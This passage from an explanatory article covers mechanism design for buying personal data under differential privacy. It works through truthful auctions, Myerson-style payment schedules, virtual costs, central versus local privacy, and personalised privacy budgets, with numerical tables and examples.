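Larger groups help only if the buyer also spends more. In the following table, the sensitivities are spread evenly up to $10, as in the group of ten, and the buyer's error is no larger than the listed error two thirds of the time.

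| People | Budget | Sellers | ε for each seller | Payment each | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | 6 | 0.25 | $1.67 | 64 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 618 | 0.0026 | 1.6 cents | 61 |
| 1,000 | $300 | 968 | 0.031 | 30 cents | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | 990 | 0.1 | 99 cents | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 9,901 | 0.010 | 10 cents | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 9,990 | 0.1 | $1.00 | 0.16 |

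A budget of $1,000 buys the same percentage accuracy from 10,000 people as from 1,000. With ten times as many people, each needs to give up only a tenth as much privacy, so each payment is a tenth as large. If the budget is instead a dollar per person, the error falls from 64 points in the group of ten to 1.6 in a group of 1,000 and 0.16 in a group of 10,000. These figures depend on the linear model of cost and exclude the expense of handling thousands of small payments.

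### What "optimal" means

Ghosh and Roth call both auctions optimal, but only among truthful schemes that satisfy the participation constraint, buy the same ε from every seller, and are envy-free. In an envy-free scheme, nobody would rather have another person's payment and privacy loss than their own, so the buyer must pay the same price to all sellers with the same ε.

Within that class, no auction can get a more accurate result from the same budget. In the group of ten, a buyer who wanted a seventh seller would have to pay all seven at least $2.33 each, or $16.33 in total. The claim for the fixed-accuracy auction is a little weaker. Ghosh and Roth prove that no scheme in the class pays less for every possible set of reports, but a scheme could pay less for some of them.

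They chose this benchmark because it had become standard for auctions in which the buyer does not know how costs are distributed. They add that the benchmark is better justified where economists know the best auction for a buyer who does know the distribution, and that auction pays everyone the same price. Nobody had worked out such an auction for private data, so they left justifying the benchmark or finding a better one as an open problem. A buyer who knew how sensitivities are distributed could set a better price. For example, a buyer who knew that the sixth of the ten people had a sensitivity of $6 could offer everyone $1.50 for ε = 1/4 and get the same six sellers for $9.

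A harder test compares the auction with a buyer who knows every sensitivity and pays people exactly their costs. In the group of ten, that buyer gets seven sellers and FairQuery gets six. *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* (Dandekar, Fawaz and Ioannidis, 2011) proved that FairQuery always gets at least half as many sellers as the informed buyer, and that no truthful auction that uses this kind of estimate and stays within its budget can guarantee more than half. The same limit holds for ordinary goods. Singer's auction reaches it for identical items, and researchers have since reached it for items of unequal value, according to *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (2025).

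Buying from half as many sellers can make the estimate much worse, because the error depends on how many people do not sell. If the informed buyer could use 900 answers out of 1,000, its error would be at most 160 two thirds of the time. An auction that got 450 sellers would meet the guarantee, but its error could reach 880.

### What the design leaves out

Everyone who sells has the same ε, and everyone else has an ε of zero. In the group of ten, the person with a sensitivity of $1 would sell more than 1/4, and the person with a sensitivity of $7 might sell 1/10, but the auction can't make either trade. Ghosh and Roth show that this costs the buyer no more than a constant factor when all answers count equally, but it costs more when they don't. A film service that predicts a new customer's rating gives more weight to customers with similar tastes, and Dandekar and colleagues prove that an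 accurate prediction then requires a different ε for different people. Their auction sets each seller's ε in proportion to the weight of that person's data, which the buyer knows in advance, rather than according to the person's reported sensitivity. *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* (2020) uses the term "truly-personalised" for schemes that can apply different levels of privacy to different people, as this auction does.

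Later designs keep most of the original conditions. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) proposes an auction for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending in their raw data. Like FairQuery, the auction must be truthful, leave nobody worse off and stay within a budget. But participants also report how much privacy loss they are willing to accept. This gives them a second number they could misreport, so the payments must make honesty the best choice for both.

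Both of Ghosh and Roth's auctions also treat the reported sensitivities as if they revealed nothing. The ε that the buyer pays for covers only the use of a person's answer, not what someone could infer from that person's high asking price or its effect on the total payment. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* calls this the insensitive value model. It is reasonable when sensitivity has little to do with the answer. But if ill people ask for more, the reports themselves reveal something about who is ill, and Ghosh and Roth prove that no auction of this kind can compensate people for that when sensitivities have no upper limit.

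## The payment schedule that makes an honest report the best choice

Ghosh and Roth's buyer knows nothing about how sensitivities are distributed, and it buys the same ε from everyone who sells. A buyer who knows the distribution can buy a lot of privacy loss from a hobbyist and a little from a contractor. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) works out what such a buyer has to pay. Its payment rule adapts one that Myerson derived in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) for a seller with a single object who doesn't know what the bidders would pay for it.

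### The model

The buyer wants to estimate an average θ, such as the average effect of a drug, from the data of n people. Each person's data is one number, which differs from θ by at most 1/2. These deviations are independent and have a known variance, VAR. The data are verifiable. Fallah and colleagues give the example of Hu-manity.co, which pays people for the right to use their medical records and collects the records itself, so sellers cannot alter them.

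Nobody else knows a person's sensitivity c, but everyone knows how sensitivities are distributed. F(c) is the share of people whose sensitivity is at most c, and the density f(c) measures how common sensitivities near c are. The model also assumes that a person's sensitivity is independent of their data.

If a person with sensitivity c reports c′, the buyer sets their privacy loss to ε(c′) and pays them t(c′). Their total cost is

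error + c × ε(c′) − t(c′).

The error is the expected squared difference between the buyer's estimate and θ. It counts as a cost because people benefit from a good estimate, for example through better treatment. Someone who stays out keeps their privacy but gets neither the payment nor the estimate, and has to guess θ from their own data. The expected squared error of that guess is VAR, so the participation constraint requires each participant's cost to be at most VAR. The buyer minimises the error plus total payments.

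The buyer loses nothing by asking people directly for their sensitivities. Instead of running a more complicated procedure in which people bid strategically, it could ask each person for their sensitivity c and place their best bid for them. People would then have no reason to lie about c. Economists call this the revelation principle.

### Deriving the payment rule

To simplify the derivation, we first leave out the error and add it back later. Each person then cares only about their surplus, which is the payment minus the cost of their privacy loss. U(c) is the surplus of an honest person with sensitivity c. We compare two people with sensitivities a and b, where a < b.

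1. If the person with sensitivity a claims b, they get the other person's payment and ε, but this ε costs them less, by (b − a) × ε(b). Honesty is best for them only if U(a) is at least U(b) + (b − a) × ε(b).
2. If the person with sensitivity b claims a, the same privacy loss costs them more, by (b − a) × ε(a). Honesty is best for them only if U(b) is at least U(a) − (b − a) × ε(a).
3. The gap U(a) − U(b) must therefore lie between (b − a) × ε(b) and (b − a) × ε(a). This is possible only if ε(b) is no larger than ε(a), so privacy loss must fall, or at least not rise, as reported sensitivity rises.
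4. As b moves closer to a, the two limits on the gap meet. Surplus therefore grows at the rate ε(c) as sensitivity falls, and U(c) equals the sum of all the ε that the schedule assigns to sensitivities above c, plus whatever the most sensitive person keeps.
5. The participation constraint requires only that the most sensitive person keeps at least zero. A buyer who wants to save money leaves them exactly zero.

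A person's payment is their privacy cost plus their surplus:

t(c) = c × ε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz, with the integral running over all z above c.

The product c × ε(c) compensates the person for their privacy loss. The integral is their information rent, which depends only on how much the buyer purchases from people more sensitive than they are. If the buyer purchased nothing from those people, the person would gain nothing by lying, and the rent would be zero.

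Ana and Ben fit this rule. She had a sensitivity of $3 and an ε of 0.5, and he had a sensitivity of $5 and an ε of 0.1. With no one between them, the buyer had to pay Ana $1.70, including a rent of 20 cents. Now suppose there are people with every sensitivity from $3 to $5, and ε falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1. The integral is the average ε of 0.3 times the $2 gap, so Ana's rent rises to 60 cents and her payment to $2.10. Her rent is higher because she has more people to imitate, and imitating any of them would leave her better off than imitating Ben.

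Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, use the rule in this form, without the error, to pay device owners in federated learning.

### A worked schedule

Suppose sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and $1 per unit of ε, the distribution that Xu and colleagues also use in their simulations. The buyer announces the schedule ε(c) = 1 − c. Someone who doesn't mind at all gets an ε of 1, and someone with a sensitivity of $1 sells nothing. The integral of 1 − z from c to 1 is (1 − c)²/2, so the payment is

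t(c) = c(1 − c) + (1 − c)²/2 = (1 − c²)/2.

Dora has a sensitivity of 20 cents. The table lists what she gets for different reports:

| Dora's report | ε | Payment | Cost of her privacy loss | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | 1.0 | 50 cents | 20 cents | 30 cents |
| $0.20 (honest) | 0.8 | 48 cents | 16 cents | 32 cents |
| $0.40 | 0.6 | 42 cents | 12 cents | 30 cents |
| $0.60 | 0.4 | 32 cents | 8 cents | 24 cents |
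| $1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Dora exaggerates her sensitivity by claiming $0.60, her rate rises from 60 to 80 cents per unit of ε, but she sells so much less that she ends up 8 cents worse off. If she understates it, she sells more ε, but the extra payment doesn't cover her extra privacy loss.

Under this schedule, a person who misreports their sensitivity loses half the square of the error, with both amounts in dollars. If Dora's report is off by 40 cents, she loses 8 cents, but if it is off by 10 cents, she loses half a cent. Someone with only a rough idea of their own sensitivity therefore loses little by guessing. But this also gives people little reason to think hard about the exact figure, so the buyer should not rely on the reports being precise.

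Dora's ε here depends only on her own report. In the full model it also depends on the others' reports, and Fallah and colleagues require honesty to be best only on average, assuming that everyone else is honest. This guarantee is weaker than Ghosh and Roth's, but it can be strengthened at no cost. In their appendix, Fallah and colleagues give a version of the payment that uses the other people's actual reports instead of averages. They also prove that, under the buyer's best schedule, a higher report never raises a person's ε, whatever the others report. With this payment and schedule, honesty is Dora's best choice even if everyone else lies.

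Fallah and colleagues' schedules are more complicated than 1 − c, and the integral has no simple formula, so the buyer has to approximate it by recalculating Dora's ε for many possible reports. The approximation leaves a small error, so Dora might still gain by lying, but the buyer can make that gain as small as it likes by computing longer.

### The same schedule as a menu

Few people could say what a unit of privacy loss costs them. The buyer doesn't have to ask. Anyone who reports c gets ε = 1 − c, so the payment can be written in terms of ε alone, as ε − ε²/2 dollars. The buyer can publish that as a price list and let people choose:

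| Privacy loss ε | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 cents |
| 0.25 | 21.9 cents |
| 0.5 | 37.5 cents |
| 0.8 | 48 cents |
| 1 | 50 cents |

The first small amount of ε earns almost $1 per unit, and the price per unit falls steadily to zero at ε = 1. Dora sells until the next bit would earn less than the 20 cents per unit it costs her, which happens at ε = 0.8. She sells the same ε for the same 48 cents as if she had honestly reported her sensitivity, but she doesn't have to state it.

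The menu also works better when the linear model of cost is wrong. Suppose Dora's expected harm grows exponentially, so that her cost is (e^ε − 1) × 20 cents. A buyer who asked for her sensitivity and assigned her an ε of 0.8 would buy more than she wants to sell at that price. With the menu, she chooses an ε of about 0.63 and receives 43 cents.

Meta's API has two versions, one that allows training and one that doesn't. A developer who splits requests between them controls how much data Meta gets, but not how much privacy they lose on the data Meta trains on. *The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning* (2023) also studies a platform with only two privacy levels, to keep the analysis manageable.

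A menu of two items, a single offer or nothing, can be a good choice for the buyer. Lecture notes by Shah, a computer scientist, give the classic result that a seller with one object and one possible customer does best with a single take-it-or-leave-it price. The same holds for a buyer who only wants a certain total of ε at the lowest cost. If sensitivities are spread evenly up to $1, half the people accept an offer of 50 cents for ε = 1, so the buyer gets an average ε of 0.5 for 25 cents per head. The graded menu gives the same average for 33 cents.

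The graded menu becomes useful because the buyer wants an accurate estimate and not simply a lot of ε. An average over 25 people is less reliable than one over 50, even if the total privacy loss is the same. Suppose there are 50 people, VAR is 1/4, which is the largest value the model allows, and the buyer spends $12.50. It weights each person's data in proportion to their ε and adds Laplace noise to the result:

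| Menu | Who sells | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 for 50 cents, or nothing | the less sensitive half | 0.115 |
| ε = 0.25 for 25 cents, or nothing | everyone | 0.133 |
| Any ε up to 0.75, for ε − 2ε²/3 dollars | everyone except the most sensitive person | 0.111 |

The graded menu gives the smallest error, but the all-or-nothing offer comes close. The model assumes that the sensitive half doesn't differ from the rest. If it did, the graded menu's advantage would be larger, because the all-or-nothing buyer gets no data from that half.

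The all-or-nothing offer in the table is also much milder than those companies make, because its larger item still limits the privacy loss to ε = 1.

Fallah and colleagues find that the best ε changes continuously with a person's sensitivity, whereas in the classic auction it would drop from everything to nothing at a threshold. This is because a person has only one set of medical records, so a buyer of private data has to spread its purchases across people. When each seller can supply as many samples as the buyer wants, as in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026), the buyer does best to purchase all of them from one seller.

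### Virtual cost

To choose a schedule, the buyer needs to know the total cost of each unit of ε. This cost exceeds the sensitivity of the person who sells the unit, because buying more ε from one person raises the rent paid to everyone less sensitive.

If 100 people have sensitivities running from one cent to $1 in steps of one cent, and the buyer raises the ε of the person at 60 cents by 0.1, it owes her 6 cents more for her loss. The person at 59 cents could now gain an extra tenth of a cent by reporting 60 cents, so the buyer must pay him a tenth of a cent more to keep his report honest. The person at 58 cents could then gain by reporting 59 cents, and the same reasoning applies to everyone below. All 59 people below her get a tenth of a cent each, which adds 5.9 cents. The whole change costs the buyer 11.9 cents, or $1.19 per unit of ε, almost twice her sensitivity.

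In general, a share F(c) of people are less sensitive than someone with sensitivity c, and f(c) measures how many people are at c and sell the extra ε. The rent per unit sold is therefore F(c)/f(c), and the full cost per unit is the virtual cost:

ψ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c).

The buyer's expected payment to a person is the average of ε(c) × ψ(c) over the distribution of c. The buyer can therefore choose ε as if it knew every person's sensitivity c and paid ψ(c) per unit of ε instead of c. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) prove the matching result for auctions, which is that the seller's expected revenue equals the winners' expected "virtual" values.

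For sensitivities spread evenly up to $1, F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so ψ(c) = 2c. Under the worked schedule, the average of 2c × (1 − c) is 1/3, which matches the 33 cents per person above. Half of this compensates them for their privacy loss and half is rent.

In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the server leaves the devices with the highest virtual costs out of training, because the noise needed to protect owners who are very sensitive about privacy would harm the shared model. In simulations with 100 devices and two standard image datasets, this raised accuracy by up to 15% over schemes that select every device equally often.

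### The regularity condition

A buyer who pays the virtual cost ψ(c) per unit of ε wants to buy less where ψ(c) is higher. Honest reporting requires ε to fall as c rises, and the buyer's choice meets this requirement if ψ(c) rises with c. A cost distribution with this property is called regular.

Regularity can fail when many people have similar, high sensitivities. Suppose a fifth of people have sensitivities spread evenly between 0 and 80 cents, and the other four fifths between 80 cents and $1. This might describe hobbyists mixed with a large group of contractors who have all signed confidentiality agreements. At 79 cents the virtual cost is $1.58, because buying more from the few people there means paying more rent to all the hobbyists below them. At 81 cents it is only 87 cents, because similar rent is spread over many more sellers. The buyer would want to purchase more from the person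 at 81 cents than from the person at 79, but then the person at 79 would gain by claiming 81.

The virtual cost can fall only where the density rises steeply, so any distribution whose density is flat or falling is regular. Fallah and colleagues note that the condition holds for a wide family of distributions, including the uniform, exponential and normal. It is a standard assumption in auction theory. Only data can show whether real privacy sensitivities satisfy it, and if they don't, the buyer needs a modified schedule.

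### When people benefit from the result

With the error back in the model, the payment becomes

t(c) = error − VAR + c × ε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz.

Taking part reduces the expected squared error of a person's estimate of θ from VAR to the buyer's smaller error. The buyer deducts the value of this improvement from the payment because the better estimate is already part of the person's compensation.

Suppose 50 people face the schedule ε(c) = 1 − c, VAR is 1/4, and people value a reduction of 1 in the squared error at $1. The buyer's error is about 0.01, and one person's report hardly changes it, so the buyer deducts 24 cents from every payment. Dora gets 24 cents instead of 48. Anyone with a sensitivity above 72 cents pays the buyer. A person with a sensitivity of $1 gives up no privacy and pays 24 cents for the estimate.

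Fallah and colleagues define payments as non-negative when they set up the model, but their formula gives negative payments whenever the buyer's estimate is better than a person's own and some people sell little or nothing. They don't discuss the conflict. The buyer can't fix it by replacing negative payments with zero, because anyone could then claim a sensitivity of $1, give up nothing and get the estimate for free. In this example, everyone with a true sensitivity above 31 cents would gain by doing so. The buyer must either collect money from these people or drop the deduction for everyone, which costs it $12 more for the 50 people.

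Collecting the money amounts to charging customers a fee for the service, with a discount that grows with the amount of data they share. Other designs can also require contributors to pay. In *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), a contributor may have to pay the broker after an unlucky draw of the data, although the expected payment to each contributor is never negative.

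The deduction depends on the assumption that people who refuse to take part get nothing. That assumption fits a private study whose results only participants see. It doesn't fit a chatbot that anyone can use, because someone who refuses to share conversations still benefits from a model trained on other people's. In their appendix, Fallah and colleagues handle this case by replacing VAR with the error the buyer would reach without this person's data, so the deduction covers only the improvement that the person's data brings.

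In the example, the error would be about 0.0101 with 49 people and 0.0099 with 50. The deduction shrinks from 24 cents to 0.03 cents, everyone who sells a noticeable amount again receives a positive payment, and the buyer's total bill rises from $4.66 to $16.65. Fallah and colleagues write in their main text that payments increase in this case and the buyer's cost decreases. The claim about cost must be a slip, because the buyer's cost is its error plus its payments, the error stays the same, and the formulas in their appendix imply a higher cost.

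The best privacy losses do not change. When the error falls by an amount worth one cent, the buyer gains that cent and can also pay each of the 50 people a cent less, for a total gain of 51 cents. This is true whether the buyer measures a person's benefit against their own guess or against an estimate made without them, since nothing it buys from the 50 affects either benchmark. Using the estimate makes the payments harder to compute, because the buyer must also work out the best schedule for every group that leaves one person out. A buyer with thousands of contributors can skip this step, since one person's data improves the result so little that the payment is practically c × ε(c) plus the integral, the rule that Xu and colleagues use.

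## How much privacy loss to buy from each person

A person's virtual cost is what each unit of their ε costs the buyer. How many units to buy depends on what the buyer does with the data. Buying more ε from one person reduces the noise in the result but makes the result depend more on that person.

### A weighted average with noise

Fallah and colleagues use a weighted average with Laplace noise. It works like the noisy total in the five-step scheme, except that the weights sum to 1. With noise of scale b, a person with weight w_i has a privacy loss of

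ε_i = w_i / b.

The buyer can't set a person's influence and privacy loss separately. Once it has chosen the noise, anyone who counts for more in the average also loses more privacy.

The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

VAR × Σ w_i² + 2b².

The first part is the ordinary error of averaging over a limited number of people, and it is smallest when all the weights are equal. The second is the variance of the noise. If the buyer uses everyone's ε in full, each weight is the person's share of the total ε, and the error becomes

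(2 + VAR × Σ ε_i²) / (Σ ε_i)².

Using every ε in full can be a mistake. Fallah and colleagues give an example in which most people are strict about privacy and a few are relaxed. With 10,000 people, 9,900 of them accept an ε of at most 0.01 and the other 100 accept up to 1. Take VAR to be 1/4 again, and call the square root of the expected squared error the typical error. The buyer's options include these:

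| ε for each of the 100 relaxed people | Their combined weight | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1, their full allowance | 50% | 2.6 |
| 0.09, the best choice | 8% | 1.45 |
| 0.01, the same as everyone else | 1% | 1.50 |
| 0, leaving them out | 0 | 1.51 |

If the buyer uses everyone's full allowance, 1% of the people make up half of the average, so the estimate is hardly better than a poll of a few hundred people. The buyer would do better to ignore that 1%. Fallah and colleagues choose equal weights, which gives the 100 relaxed people a hundredth of the privacy loss they would accept. Using full allowances is a bigger mistake in larger groups. With a million people, of whom 1,000 accept an ε of 1 and the rest 0.001, the typical error is 0.15 points with equal weights and 0.79 with full allowances.

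Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade (2023), in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands*, work out the best weights of this kind. Strict people get exactly the ε they ask for. Everyone else gets the same capped amount,

(8 + Σ ε_i²) / Σ ε_i,

where both sums run over the strict people only. (The 8 is 2/VAR when VAR is 1/4.) In their example 1,000 people ask for an ε of 0.1, so the cap is (8 + 10)/100 = 0.18. Everyone who would have accepted 0.5 or more gets 0.18, including people who don't care about privacy at all. A buyer who already has a private dataset may therefore gain nothing extra if some of the people in it agree to make their data public.

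### How close this comes to the best possible

A cleverer method than a weighted average might do better. Fallah and colleagues limit how much better, for cases where nobody's ε exceeds 1. Sort the people from strictest to most relaxed and pick any number k. No method that respects everyone's ε can push the worst-case squared error below a constant times

1 / (n − k + (ε_1 + … + ε_k)²).

The formula counts the n − k people who are least strict about privacy as if they had given their exact numbers, and counts the k strictest as a number of exact answers equal to the square of their total ε. It holds for every k, so the k that gives the largest value sets the limit. In the example with 10,000 people, that is k = 5,000. The strictest 5,000 have a total ε of 50, which is worth 2,500 exact answers, so all 10,000 people together are worth at most about 7,500.

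Fallah and colleagues' weighted average comes within a factor of log(n + 1) of this limit, again up to a constant. Chaudhuri and colleagues remove the logarithm and allow any ε above 1. The constant they prove is large, 226,816 (512 × 443), because they did not try to keep it small. Their random trials suggest that the factor of 443 could be reduced to 4.

Their simulations give a better idea of practice. They drew ε for 1,000 people at random, once from a wide range and once from a narrow one, and compared six methods. Converted to typical errors in percentage points, the results are:

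| Method | ε from 0.018 to 7.4 | ε from 0.05 to 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights, with the cap | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Weights proportional to ε, without a cap | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Each person adds their own noise | 2.7 | 52 |
| Strict people's data used less often | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Fallah and colleagues' weights | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The strictest person's ε for everyone | 7.8 | 2.9 |

Fallah and colleagues' weights do badly because they cap ε too low. Chaudhuri and colleagues report a gap of two orders of magnitude in the narrow range, but their figures are natural logarithms, so they imply a squared error only about seven times as large.

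The purchase scheme doesn't have this weakness, because the buyer chooses each ε and has no reason to pay for an allowance it won't use.

### The best purchase under central privacy

Since the buyer uses all the ε it pays for, each person's weight is their share of the total. For a given set of reports, Fallah and colleagues' buyer picks the ε_i, none of them negative, that minimise

(n + 1) × (2 + VAR × Σ ε_i²) / (Σ ε_i)² + Σ ψ_i × ε_i,

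where ψ_i is person i's virtual cost. The fraction is the squared error, and the last sum is the cost of the privacy. The factor n + 1 includes the n payments that a better estimate reduces.

In the solution, person i sells

ε_i = (λ − ψ_i) × S² / (2(n + 1) × VAR)

if their virtual cost is below a cutoff λ, and nothing otherwise. S is the total ε that the buyer purchases. The cutoff is what the first sliver of ε is worth to the buyer when it comes from someone whose data it isn't using yet. From anyone cheaper than that, the buyer keeps purchasing. Each further sliver gives the same person more weight and is worth a little less, and the buyer stops when the next one is worth only the person's virtual cost.

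The difficulty is that λ, S and the set of sellers all depend on one another. The problem is also not convex: a plan can be better than all similar plans without being the best overall. Fallah and colleagues notice that it becomes convex once S is fixed, and that each S goes with one λ. Their Algorithm 1 therefore searches over λ alone:

1. Work out everyone's virtual cost and sort the list from lowest to highest.
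2. For each i from 1 to n, suppose that only the i cheapest people sell. Then λ must lie between the virtual costs of person i and person i + 1. The best λ in that range is one of at most six points: the two ends and up to four solutions of an equation of the fourth degree.
3. Compare the n results and keep the λ with the lowest total cost.
4. Give an ε of zero to everyone above the cutoff, and the amount in the formula to everyone below it.

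Running totals make the second step equally quick for every i, so sorting takes most of the computing time and the algorithm can handle millions of people. The proof in the appendix is a better guide for programming the algorithm than the printed listing, which selects the highest total cost in step 3 instead of the lowest and leaves VAR out of one of the running totals.

### A check with 1,000 people

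Suppose sensitivities in the population are spread evenly between 0 and $1, and 1,000 people all report 50 cents. As before, VAR is 1/4, and the buyer and each person value a reduction of 1 in the squared error at $1. Everyone's virtual cost is $1, so everyone sells the same ε. If S is the total ε, the noise costs the buyer $1,001 × 2/S² and the privacy costs it $1 × S. The sum of these costs is lowest when S³ = 4 × 1,001, so S is 15.9 and each person's ε is about 0.016. The typical error is 9 percentage points.

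The cutoff is a virtual cost of $1.03, only three cents above what everyone has. One person's ε therefore depends very strongly on whether they are cheaper or dearer than the rest. If 999 people report 50 cents, the last person gets the following:

| Last person's report | Their ε |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.53 |
| $0.25 | 0.27 |
| $0.40 | 0.12 |
| $0.50 | 0.016 |
| $0.52 | 0 |

Someone who reports 40 cents sells seven times as much as everyone else, and someone who reports 52 cents sells nothing.

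People's sensitivities usually differ. If the 1,000 reports are spread evenly from 0 to $1, like the population, the cutoff falls to a virtual cost of 23 cents, and the buyer buys only from the 116 people whose sensitivities are below 11.6 cents. The least sensitive person sells an ε of 0.64, someone at 5 cents sells 0.37, and the amount falls to zero at the cutoff. The typical error falls to 6.6 points, because a few people now sell ε very cheaply. The other 884 people sell nothing, so the estimate depends on the assumption that they don't differ from the 116.

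### Local privacy

Under local privacy, each device adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε_i, so the buyer receives numbers with a variance of VAR + 2/ε_i² each. The best average weights each number by 1 divided by its variance, so the buyer's problem is to minimise

(n + 1) / Σ [1 / (VAR + 2/ε_i²)] + Σ ψ_i × ε_i.

Fallah and colleagues also prove that, when nobody's ε exceeds 1, no local method can beat this average by more than a constant factor. The average's squared error is then roughly 1/Σ ε_i².

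With VAR at 1/4, a number sent at ε = 0.1 contributes 0.12% as much as an exact number, and one sent at ε = 0.2 contributes 0.5%. Doubling ε doubles the price but makes the contribution about four times as large, so the buyer should get 0.2 from one person rather than 0.1 from each of two. These increasing returns last until ε reaches √(2/(3 × VAR)), or 1.63 here. Beyond that, each further increase in ε from the same person adds less than the one before.

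This is why the problem isn't convex. Buying from Ana alone and buying from Ben alone may both be good plans, but buying half as much from each is worse than either. A program that starts from some plan and improves it in small steps can get stuck. For the 1,000 people with a virtual cost of $1, the best plan that buys the same amount from everyone gets an ε of 0.16 from each, at a total cost of $238, counting both error and privacy. Buying an ε of 2.9 from 13 people and nothing from the other 987 lowers the total to $75 and the typical error from 28 points to 19.

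Fallah and colleagues solve the problem approximately. For each seller, two values of ε balance the cost of a little more privacy loss against its benefit, one below the turning point of √(2/(3 × VAR)) and one above it. They prove that every seller takes the higher value, except possibly the one with the highest virtual cost, and that anyone with a higher virtual cost than the sellers sells nothing. Algorithm 2 tries every possible number of sellers with a fine grid of values for the total information in the data. If several people tie for the highest virtual cost, it also tries every split between them. Each combination determines everyone's ε, and the algorithm keeps the one with the lowest cost. With a fine enough grid, the result is as close to the best as the buyer wants. Computer scientists call this a polynomial-time approximation scheme, because the running time grows only as a power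 of the number of people and of the precision.

Because VAR can't exceed 1/4, the higher value of ε is always at least 1.63, which is outside the range in which Fallah and colleagues prove that Laplace noise is close to the best choice. The linear model of cost also fails at such values. At ε = 2.9, a person's real loss can be almost six times c × ε. A cautious buyer would limit ε to 1. In the example, that means buying from about 47 people for a total of $95, still well below $238.

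### What it costs not to trust the buyer

The two versions are easiest to compare when everyone has the same ε. With 10,000 people, an ε of 0.1 and VAR at 1/4, the squared errors are:

- Central: (2 + 0.25 × 100) / 1,000² = 0.000027, a typical error of half a percentage point.
- Local: (0.25 + 200) / 10,000 = 0.02, a typical error of 14 points.

Under central privacy the buyer adds noise once, while under local privacy each of the 10,000 devices adds its own. Some of this noise cancels in the average, but the variance of what remains is 10,000 times larger than under central privacy. To match the central result, the local buyer would need to recruit 7.4 million people or buy an ε of 10 from each of the 10,000. For yes-or-no data, the devices could flip answers at random instead of adding Laplace noise, but this only cuts the squared error to 0.01.

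Fallah and colleagues prove that a central weighted average is at least as accurate as a local one at the same ε levels, so the central buyer's total cost is never higher. The two costs are equal when all the data comes from one person, which happens in their two-person example when one person is much more privacy-sensitive than the other. For the 1,000 people above, the total cost is $24 for the central buyer and $75 for the local buyer.

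Local privacy doesn't always mean a larger ε for each person, although the buyer needs more data. Under the local plan, 987 of the 1,000 people sell nothing, but each of them sells 0.016 under the central plan. Fallah and colleagues explain why the central buyer is slower to drop someone. Dropping a person raises everyone else's weight, which raises their ε and their pay, whereas the local buyer can change the weights after the devices have added their noise without raising anyone's ε or pay. Their proof assumes that people with equal virtual costs sell equal amounts, which isn't the cheapest plan here, but their conclusion still holds.

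### Is one ε for everyone good enough?

Giving each person their own ε makes a scheme harder to audit, to explain, and to adjust when people join or leave. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, examine how much accuracy it adds by comparing the best weighted average with a simpler method. In that method, the buyer picks a threshold ε, discards the data of everyone who asked for a smaller one, and gives everyone else the threshold ε and equal weight. Earlier work had mostly compared individual ε values with giving everyone the strictest person's ε, and one very cautious person can ruin the accuracy of that approach.

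With a mix of private and public data, the simple method's squared error is at most twice that of the best weighted average. Suppose 10,000 people allow an ε of 0.001 and 12 people have made their answers public. Either group alone gives a typical error of about 14 points, while combining them with the right weights gives 10. The simple method can't combine them well because it must either ignore the 10,000 or protect the 12 just as strictly. When one group is much more informative than the other, the simple method can rely on that group and lose almost no accuracy.

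With two finite levels the factor is at most 4. The noise depends on the total ε that the buyer uses. One of the two possible thresholds always captures at least half of that total, so the noise is at most twice as large and its variance at most four times. Cyffers and Ziani show that the factor can exceed 2 with an example of just two people, who accept an ε of 1/2 and 1:

- With a threshold of 1/2, the buyer uses both people and the squared error is 1/8 + 2 = 17/8.
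- With a threshold of 1, it uses only the second person and the error is 1/4 + 2 = 9/4.
- With weights of one third and two thirds, the error is 37/36.

The best threshold is therefore 2.07 times worse than the weighted average. Neither estimate is useful, because the data lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and always guessing zero would give a squared error of at most 1/4. But the weighted average is also more accurate in larger groups. If 1,000 people accept an ε of 0.01 and another 1,000 accept 0.02, the typical error is 7.2 points with the best threshold and 4.9 with the best weights.

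With many levels, no constant limits how much worse the simple method can be than the weighted average. Cyffers and Ziani construct a group with one person at ε = 1, two at 1/2, four at 1/4, and so on. Whatever threshold the buyer chooses, the number of people left times their ε stays below 2, so the noise stays above a fixed level. The weighted average uses a total ε equal to the number of levels. The construction resembles a distribution from auction theory that brings a seller the same revenue at every price. With ten levels and 1,023 people, the simple method's squared error is 20 times larger. In general, it is larger by a factor of at most (1 + log₂ n)², or the square of the number of levels if that is smaller.

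Such large factors again occur where the simple estimate is useless. With 1,023 people, its typical error is 71 points, compared with 16 for the weighted average. If every level has 100 times as many people, the simple estimate's squared error is only 4.4 times that of the weighted average, and their typical errors are 0.72 and 0.35 points. A buyer with that much data may well prefer the simpler method.

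A buyer who pays for privacy chooses each person's ε, whereas Cyffers and Ziani take these levels as given. In the example with 1,000 evenly spread sensitivities, the sliding schedule has a total cost of about $7.20, counting error and the virtual cost of privacy. A buyer who had to buy the same ε from every seller would do best to buy 0.42 from each of the 85 least sensitive people, for a total cost of about $7.55, which is only 5% more.

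These comparisons cover only estimating an average. Cyffers and Ziani point out that researchers know the best method for unequal levels only in the simplest cases. Weighted averages are optimal for two levels, but nobody has shown whether they remain so for more, and researchers know of no near-optimal method even for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The results also assume Laplace noise and the strict definition of ε. Under the looser definitions that engineers often use when training models, privacy losses add up differently, which might change the comparison. Cyffers and Ziani conjecture that the gains from individual levels will be modest for other tasks too.

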